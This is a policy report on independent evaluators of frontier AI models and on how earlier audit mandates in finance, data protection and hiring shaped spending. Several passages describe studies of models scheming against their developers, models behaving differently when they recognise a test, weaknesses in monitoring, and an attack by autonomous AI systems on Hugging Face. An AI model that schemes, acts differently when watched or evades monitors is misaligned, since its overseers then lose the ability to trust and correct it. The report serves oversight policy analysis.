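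## Where frontier evaluators and laboratory safety teams work

Few organisations outside government test whether a frontier model would deceive its developers, and AI companies tend to use the same ones. A firm that audits banks' credit models could not easily do this work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the outside testers of its o3 model: the American and British government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. All of them worked with early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the versions OpenAI was considering for release.

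### The main evaluators

The table shows five organisations that had agreed by November 2026 to work inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Dates from | Where it began | Main work on frontier models | Inside which company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, now part of Accenture | 2014 | London | Adversarial testing, tests of safeguards | Anthropic |
| METR | 2022 | Berkeley, California | Long tasks done without help; how far AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI |
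| Apollo Research | 2023 | London | Scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer | OpenAI |
| Transluce | 2024 | San Francisco | Tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents; incident investigations | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | 2024 | San Francisco | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | OpenAI |

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is sending six to OpenAI. Together, the two teams are about an eighth the size of AISI's technical staff.

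Many evaluators cooperate through the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) discusses several of the Forum's twelve member organisations, including METR, Guidelight AI Standards and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* event notice describes a public launch in San Diego, with a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025.

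Outside testing of frontier models began before there were any rules on it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The team that became METR was among GPT-4's testers. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the same month as Britain's white paper and more than two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied.

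The later founding dates are harder to interpret. Apollo launched two months after both the white paper and GPT-4, and GPT-4 gave people worried about deceptive AI a more pressing reason to start an organisation. Transluce and Goodfire both began while President Biden's executive order was in force. That order did not require developers to hire outsiders, and both organisations were still finding work with developers almost two years after President Trump revoked it.

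None of the five began in the EU, the only one of the three regimes whose law requires developers to evaluate frontier models. The list may favour organisations near San Francisco, where the two companies that chose these evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI, are based. The EU has its own specialists, such as SaferAI in France. Still, if the AI Act had made the EU the centre of frontier evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have hired at least one organisation from there.

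### From testing a model to working inside the company

Until 2026 an outside evaluation usually meant remote access to a nearly finished model for a short time. The American nonprofit METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in this way, on five tasks over ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version. METR published it on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic had apparently not submitted the model to AISI, a British government institute, so METR was able to test it before release but AISI was not.

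Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why short tests at the end of development are not enough. A model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, months before anyone outside sees it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Transluce found in August that frontier models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

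Embedded evaluators are meant to solve some of these problems by working inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, read internal records and question the people who built it. METR took a step in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each developer before publishing a joint one.

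On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Outside evaluators would check that the companies kept their promises. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting some evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

Six days later Anthropic announced that Accenture, the consulting company, would be its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty in charge. In October Anthropic also gave METR's six evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has held early discussions with others. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's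 conclusions.

A laboratory can remove much of the evidence for an outside evaluator's conclusions. METR's first embedded assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors. METR could describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that the published evidence does not fully support the conclusions, but they have to trust METR about the rest.

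### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms.

Apollo's team will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact evidence solely because a finding is unfavourable.

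METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. In one, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions), choosing its own priorities within the agreed access. In the other, it will look for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its models. Transluce is also taking part in the programme, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

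Goodfire's researchers will instead study the inside of models to help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, and OpenAI's staff will be the main readers of their findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit. That seems right, but it is still safety engineering, and OpenAI may make more use of it than of a critical report. The word "embedded" can therefore describe both outside evaluators and researchers who help with a developer's own work.

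Several researchers complained that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

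OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A pilot can reasonably start small, but an employee worried about a model is unlikely to raise the concern with an outsider who must first tell the employer.

### What prompted the change

The immediate cause was an attack during the summer by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. NPR reports that Altman's promise came after details of the attack had shaken the field and after Anthropic had said it would admit evaluators. Apollo argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The attack was therefore a reason to give evaluators this kind of access, not just to do more testing.

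Competition spread the idea of using outside evaluators, because once Anthropic had committed to it, any rival that refused would have looked as if it had something to hide. Within days the leaders of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also spoke in favour of it, judging by posts cited in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). So far this is the opposite of the race to the bottom that supporters of binding duties fear, but it may not last, since a public promise is easy to make and evaluators get access only later.

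The White House Accord cannot have caused pledges made more than two weeks earlier, but it probably helped turn them into contracts. Anthropic cited both its own pledge and the Accord when it admitted METR. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting the Accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord asks for an outside auditor but does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI could meet this weaker standard and claim to have kept its word to the president without fully keeping Altman's public promise.

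Companies may also have wanted to avoid a law. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and that developers were choosing evaluators while they waited for legislation or further action from Washington. The threat of regulation can lead to spending without a statute, but the public statements do not show how much this threat influenced the companies.

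The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains less about where evaluators work than its text suggests. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

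The code gives frontier evaluators a nearly guaranteed market, but that market shrinks when evaluators are scarce. The code does not require employee-like access, and developers had the code for more than a year before they offered any such access. Short tests by METR or Apollo already counted as outside evaluation.

European officials are following the companies on embedding evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on how embedded evaluations should work. The AI Office is asking who is qualified to do them, what evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and when a developer may redact a report. It cites the Forum's letter as an example of the approach. It also asks whether a regulator should grade evaluators. If the answers shape European practice, a voluntary American experiment could become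 a condition of selling in Europe, and evaluators would have customers who could not easily stop using them.

### What an evaluation costs

Salaries used to be the main cost of testing a frontier model. Model access can now cost more, because evaluators run large numbers of AI agents on long tasks. In October 2026 METR put the cost of model access for six days of work at about $400,000, and estimated that two months would cost $10 million or more. Six engineers on $400,000 a year each would together earn about $400,000 in two months, roughly the cost of six days of model access.

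A two-month assessment would cost as much as the American testing institute's entire 2024 budget, or roughly as much as the European Commission's contracts for outside help with assessing risks.

An evaluator has three realistic ways to cover such a bill. It can ask the developer for free access, which costs the developer far less than the list price but leaves the evaluator dependent on a gift. It can charge the developer, as an accountant would. It can also ask donors, though those rich enough to give millions of dollars for AI evaluation often made their money in technology. Selling software to other customers may help, and both Apollo and Transluce offer monitoring or analysis tools, but a small organisation would have to sell a lot to fund one long assessment.

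METR tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Unpaid evaluators still need access to the developer's model, and at current prices, free access is worth more than many research grants.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture uses the second method on a much larger scale. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company's average of at least $200 million a year would be well above AISI's budget, even on the most generous reading of the British government's announcements. No law required either company to make this investment. But an expectation is not a contract, and building capacity could include training staff and selling services to other customers.

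Anthropic itself says that paying an evaluator directly is the wrong way to fund one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. On the day Anthropic and Accenture announced their agreement, the Forum published its conditions for credible evaluators, one of which was that they should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture does not meet that condition because it is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

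One advantage Accenture has over a charity is its size. It takes in about $70 billion a year and would survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might not. A small evaluator can be free of commercial ties and still be too small to risk a dispute with a lab.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues that the problem goes beyond who pays for a single test. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the organisations evaluating those companies, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good and has long treated AI as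 a serious danger. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an "independent" evaluator of oil companies if its funding and staff had similar ties to the oil industry.

Some criticism of METR draws on its own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there, while a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave.

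A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. His connection to METR is older than the investigation, because METR began as a team in his former research organisation.

Auditors who work inside a company may become loyal to it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, described auditors who get a desk, join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people above all, so keeping them out of the building would be a poor solution.

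The evaluators have tried to answer these objections with rules. The Forum wants developers to embed several organisations at once, let them speak directly to the board, and protect them from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of these gaps look fixable with stricter disclosure and a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have evaluated. The fear of losing access is harder to remove, because it remains even when everyone is honest and no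 one is paid.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked in a laboratory are the best qualified to examine one. A rule that excluded everyone with such experience would leave few people able to do the work. The critics have also shown that ties exist, but not that they have changed any findings. METR's November report on Anthropic alarmed many readers and led some to call for new regulation, which would be unexpected if METR were protecting its host. But one critical report cannot settle the matter, because outsiders would not notice if an evaluator chose to drop a concern.

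Public evaluators have their own problems. AISI has depended on developers' goodwill. Officials at the US government's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

A compulsory levy could help more than further promises. If every large developer had to pay into a fund, and an independent body chose the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose income over an unfavourable report. A legal right of access would address evaluators' fear of being sent away. Neither measure would need detailed rules about how to make a model safe. Developers are unlikely to set up such a system among themselves, because any company that stayed out would save money and keep control over who examines it.

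### Where the laboratories place their own safety staff

Developers employ most of the safety engineers who work on frontier models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in San Francisco. All three also employ researchers in other cities, including Zurich. They do not regularly publish how many safety staff they have in each place, so claims that one country has more than another usually rest on job advertisements or researchers' public profiles.

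Job advertisements are a poor measure of where safety engineers work, because a company may list the same post in London, San Francisco and New York and fill it once, or not at all. Job titles are also unreliable. An "alignment researcher" clearly counts, but an engineer who protects a model from theft may be listed under security, and one who builds filters for harmful images under product development. A count based on the word "safety" would miss both and would include people who write policy papers.

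The reasons companies give for opening offices are firmer evidence, though they rarely concern safety staff alone. When OpenAI announced its London office in June 2023, its first outside the United States, it praised the city's talent and said the new teams would support its work on safe AI. It did not cite Britain's light rules as a reason. In late 2024 it opened an office in Zurich after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's office there. They worked on image models rather than safety, but the episode shows that a laboratory will open an office where a few people it wants already work. Switzerland has no general AI statute, and neither did the United States, where OpenAI could have asked the researchers to move.

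Strict rules do not keep companies away either. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, after the AI Act's duties on its models took effect, citing fast-growing sales in the region. Those offices mainly serve customers, so they are very weak evidence of where companies locate safety research. Companies also have reasons not to mention regulation in press releases, whether they like a country's rules or fear them.

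Embedding evaluators in laboratories is likely to concentrate the work further. OpenAI's evaluators will use a secure environment on its premises, and METR's team has moved into Anthropic's. A London organisation that wins such a contract may keep its headquarters and pay its taxes in Britain while its best engineers spend months in California. Britain would gain most if Google DeepMind admitted evaluators on similar terms, because much of what they would need to see and many of the people they would need to question are in London.

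## What earlier regulation did to investment and to the demand for audits

AI companies and evaluators choose locations for many reasons, so where they locate cannot show a rule's effect. Older regulation offers better comparisons. When a law takes effect on a known date, or covers some firms but not similar ones, researchers can compare investment before and after the law, or between the two groups. Most of this research measures something other than safety spending, so each case applies only partly to AI.

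### British banks before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks until 2013, relied on broad principles and expected banks' managers to apply them. Ministers praised this as "light-touch" regulation. In *The Turner Review* of March 2009, the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, called the phrase "somewhat of a caricature", since the FSA had clear rules and often used its powers. But he accepted that the FSA had trusted markets to correct themselves and managers to judge their banks' risks better than a regulator could.

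If this freedom encourages companies to invest in safety, the banks should have built good risk controls, but the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) did not. It failed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to prevent a collapse.

From 2006, the FSA offered banks a reward for good controls. A well-run and cooperative firm could earn a "regulatory dividend", such as less frequent assessments or a lower capital requirement. RBS received one in both 2006 and 2007, according to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011). In 2005 the FSA listed 42 issues for the bank to deal with, but in 2007 it listed only 16. Meanwhile, supervisors missed serious weaknesses in the risk reporting, stress tests and price checks at RBS's investment banking arm. In April 2007 an FSA panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for that year's review.

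The reward did not work because the FSA seldom checked whether a bank deserved it, and supervisors relied heavily on managers' assurances. In 2005 the FSA's chairman reassured Tony Blair, then prime minister, that only six of its staff supervised HSBC, and the team for RBS was about the same size. A bank could therefore earn the reward by appearing well run, while spending less than good management would require. The FSA later concluded that it had rewarded firms for controls that should have been the minimum.

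Two other programmes did make banks spend. "Treating Customers Fairly" was a broad principle, but the FSA set deadlines for it in 2008, required extensive documentation and sent supervisors to check. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, was far more detailed. It let a large bank calculate its own risks if the regulator approved its models. A bank the size of RBS could need more than a hundred such models. Turner wrote that Basel II took up "very large skilled resources" across the banks.

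Neither programme kept the banks safe. The FSA found that its work on Basel II had not made any major bank significantly more robust, because the agreement did not address how little capital banks held overall. Banks put their effort into whatever supervisors examined, whether the requirement was a broad principle or a detailed formula. AI developers may do the same and neglect dangers that evaluators don't ask about.

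The FSA also found it hard to punish failure without agreed standards. RBS had joined a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from the bank. The FSA's lawyers thought a case over RBS's poor research would almost certainly fail, partly because no code specified how much research was enough. A regulator that accused an AI developer of inadequate testing could have the same difficulty.

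Light supervision does not explain the crisis by itself. In Turner's comparison, the United States and Spain supervised banks much more intensively than Britain did, and Canada's approach was closer to Britain's. One American regulator had more than 30 staff on site at a bank of Citibank's size. Yet American banks failed too, while Canada and Spain had suffered less by early 2009. Turner thought specific rules on reserves, mortgages and borrowing probably mattered more than the style of supervision.

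These reviews judged the quality of banks' controls, not how much banks spent on them, so the case cannot show that light-touch regulation reduced spending. It does show that principles and a promise of lighter treatment were not enough to produce good controls at RBS. The accountants' body ICAEW defended principles-based regulation after the crisis, but its *In defence of principles based regulation* (2009) said that the approach needs skilled supervisors who challenge managers.

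### Clearer rules without heavier duties

Companies can gain certainty without new duties, and two studies measure what that certainty is worth to them. Abiri quoted the first study's figures on the British financial regulator's original sandbox.

Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares those already inside with others at the same date. The 15% rise in capital and the 50% better chance of raising any come from this comparison. Entrants also survived longer and filed more patents. This method gives better evidence than simply comparing entrants with all other firms, because the regulator chooses promising applicants, who might have raised more money anyway. But a firm may also apply just when it is preparing to seek investors, and the method cannot fully rule that out.

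VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that financial start-ups sell new products under uncertain rules, and that investors know much less about those products than the founders do. A place in the sandbox could help with both problems. Other companies may benefit too, since *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found positive effects beyond the firms that took part.

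An AI assurance start-up has a similar problem, since its investors cannot tell whether regulators will accept a new testing method. A sandbox might help it raise money if the regulator said publicly which evidence it had accepted. However, the British study measured capital raised for any purpose, so an entrant could have spent all of it on marketing.

The second study, Stern's *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), compared the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk medical device with the companies that followed. The first companies waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

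The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay in approval. Approval became faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted. A company therefore has a reason to let a competitor go first and work out with the regulator how to test the product. Small companies, which are least able to withstand the delay, were less likely to go first.

The same problem is worse in AI safety testing, because the first developer to make a convincing case that a model is safe has to invent much of the method, and its rivals can copy whatever the regulator accepts. Published guidance would reduce that disadvantage without placing new obligations on developers. But the companies Stern studied already needed approval before they could sell, so guidance made a compulsory process easier. It might do much less where a company can skip the process.

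Two further studies of devices differ on how much testing regulators should require before sale. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, used official records, patents and insurance claims to study American devices for which the regulator had relaxed its rules. Innovation increased, especially among smaller firms, without a rise in severe injuries or malfunctions. Severe incidents fell for mature technologies and where injured patients could more easily win damages. Rogers's explanation is that standards and liability had replaced review before sale.

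*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares European and American rules on new devices. Its model implies that without the information from compulsory testing, buyers would find new devices too risky and the market would shut down. American requirements were close to the best level, while Europe could have increased economic benefit by about 20% by requiring more testing before sale.

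These results are consistent with each other if testing matters most when nobody yet knows how good a product is. Rogers's case for relaxing the rules is strongest for technologies that doctors and engineers already understand. Software that sorts invoices may now be that well understood, but frontier models are not. Frontier models also lack the agreed standards and settled liability that seem to have protected patients.

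### Data protection law and venture capital

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the case opponents of strict rules cite most often. Legislators passed it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after the law took effect. If both had been following similar trends, a gap that opened in May 2018 would probably be due to the law.

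The 2018 paper reported 17.6% fewer European deals and 39.6% less money per deal after GDPR, relative to the United States, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The paper estimated a smaller drop in total funding of about 15%, or $3.38 million a week from an average of $23.18 million for each state and broad type of technology. The later journal version also compared Europe with the rest of the world, and AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR* gives its result as a fall of 36%. All of these estimates show a fall, but its size depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

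The journal article *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* also reports that investment fell most for new companies, companies that handle a lot of data and companies that sell to consumers. Many AI start-ups are all three. Investment fell mainly after the law took effect and changed much less in the two years between its passage and that date. If investors react to the AI Act in the same way, the largest effect on makers of high-risk systems may not appear until the end of 2027.

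A later study suggests that part of the law's effect was on who invested. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, combined three comparisons: Europe with the United States, industries that use a lot of personal data with others, and the years before the law with those after. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. American investors also led fewer rounds, and lead investors tended to be closer to the companies they backed. Distant investors may have found it harder to judge how a European start-up would cope with the new law. If so, clearer guidance might have kept some of them.

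Neither study measures the long-term effect, because the data stop in 2019, less than two years after the law took effect. Jin and Wagman worked on both, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Wagman had support from Data Catalyst, a technology policy group.

A fall in venture capital does not show that spending on privacy fell. When a bank hires a data protection officer or buys software to track customers' consent, it pays from its ordinary budget, not with venture capital. The GDPR could therefore have reduced investment in start-ups and increased spending on privacy at the same time.

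The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created customers for companies that sell compliance. OneTrust, one of the best known, was founded in Atlanta in 2016, the year the law passed. One company's success is weak evidence about total spending, but it does show that an American company could profit from a European law without moving to Europe.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for a compulsory AI audit. Since 5 July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people has had to commission an independent bias audit every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

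The audit is mainly a simple calculation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Dividing the women's selection rate (40%) by the men's (50%) gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not require any particular result.

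Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the findings are more informative about professional jobs than about jobs in shops or warehouses.

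The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a manager's, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

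Employers also spent more on audits than the published reports show. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which could cost far more than the fine. Withholding poor results helps explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry thought that many tools would fail that test.

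### A small market for simple audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits by 11 auditors. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, or about nine in 16 months, and BABL AI produced 16%.

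Nobody has published what employers paid in total. If each of the 44 reports had cost $50,000, the whole market would have been worth $2.2 million over the period, or $200,000 per auditor. Unpublished audits would add to this, but even a market several times larger would support only a few small firms. Repeat business was also unreliable. The law requires a new audit every year, but for the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

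Most of the audits used real data from past applicants, but 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had given imaginary applicants random scores, which show almost nothing about how a tool treats real people. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers calculated that 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8 if these applicants resembled the others, and that 70% could be if they all belonged to one group, which is an extreme assumption.

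In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was higher than 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the law requires. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, which gives employers room to shop for a lenient auditor.

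The fixed part of the audit has become even cheaper. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their audit company, Eticas, built software to run the tests that Local Law 144 requires. The software helps employers and frees auditors for harder work. But an employer that only wants to comply has no reason to buy that harder work, so requiring a simple calculation may create demand for a software subscription.

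City officials did little to change employers' minds. The law relies on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, criticised the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to the announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble detecting breaches when employers did not disclose their use of AI. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one.

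### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create.

This audit is much harder for a platform to avoid than New York's is for an employer. The European Commission publishes a list of the services the rules cover, currently around two dozen, so anyone can see whether a report is missing. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for other breaches of the Act, so companies have reason to take the threat of a fine seriously.

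Most of the work seems to have gone to large professional services firms. EY audited Google and Meta in the first round, which the companies published in late 2024. Such an audit covers dozens of legal duties across a global company, and an accountancy firm can assign a large team to it at short notice. Holistic AI, a specialist, won the audit of Wikipedia, so specialists can compete for smaller clients. The Act does not require reports to state the auditor's fee, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much auditors earn from the mandate.

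*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that lawmakers in America and Europe are often vague about what "auditing" an AI system means. Much of a platform audit consists of checking documents and procedures. If EU legislators required similar audits of frontier models, the big accountancy firms could probably do those checks, but they would need to hire or subcontract the few people who can test whether a model deceives its developers.

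### Why some mandates led to more spending than others

| Rule | Who decides whether it applies | What a company risks by ignoring it | How settled the test was | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approval of high-risk devices | The regulator | It cannot sell the device | Settled for familiar devices, less so for new types | Large |
| Basel II risk models | The regulator, for banks that want to use their own models | It must use standard calculations | Detailed | Very large |
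| Treating Customers Fairly | The regulator | Action by its supervisor | A broad principle | Substantial work on documents and procedures |
| EU platform audits | The European Commission | A fine of up to 6% of turnover | Still developing | A yearly audit for every listed service; fees unknown |
| New York's hiring audits | The employer | A fine of up to $1,500 a day, usually after a complaint | A set formula that auditors applied inconsistently | Small |

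An agreed test does not seem to be enough to make companies spend. New York's law had a specific formula, but companies did more work under Treating Customers Fairly, a vague principle, because supervisors came to check.

Letting employers decide whether their hiring tools were covered probably did more damage in New York than the low fines. An official has to investigate how an employer makes hiring decisions before the city can fine it for lacking an audit. If the city had published a list of covered employers, it could have fined those without an audit quickly. Weak enforcement and employers' wide discretion therefore made each other worse, and five cases are too few to separate their effects precisely.

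Standards affect what companies' spending achieves more than how much they spend. Banks spent heavily on Basel II models and still failed, and some New York employers paid for audits based on invented applicants. In both cases, companies could meet the formal requirement without reducing the main risk.

The AI Act is stricter than New York's law about which systems it covers, but it leaves providers some discretion. A provider may conclude that a system in a listed high-risk area is not high-risk, for example because it only does narrow preparatory work. It cannot do so if the system profiles individuals, as most software that ranks job applicants probably does. The White House Accord's scope is clear because the companies signed it by name, but they face no penalty, and there is no agreement yet on what their auditors should test.

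New York may soon provide a better test of these explanations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement department now has more money and staff. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the federal consumer protection agency and favours tougher enforcement. If Levine pursues employers under Local Law 144 and many more of them publish audits, weak enforcement was the main obstacle. If most employers reply that the law does not apply to their software, the city will have to change the law's definition before auditors get much more work.
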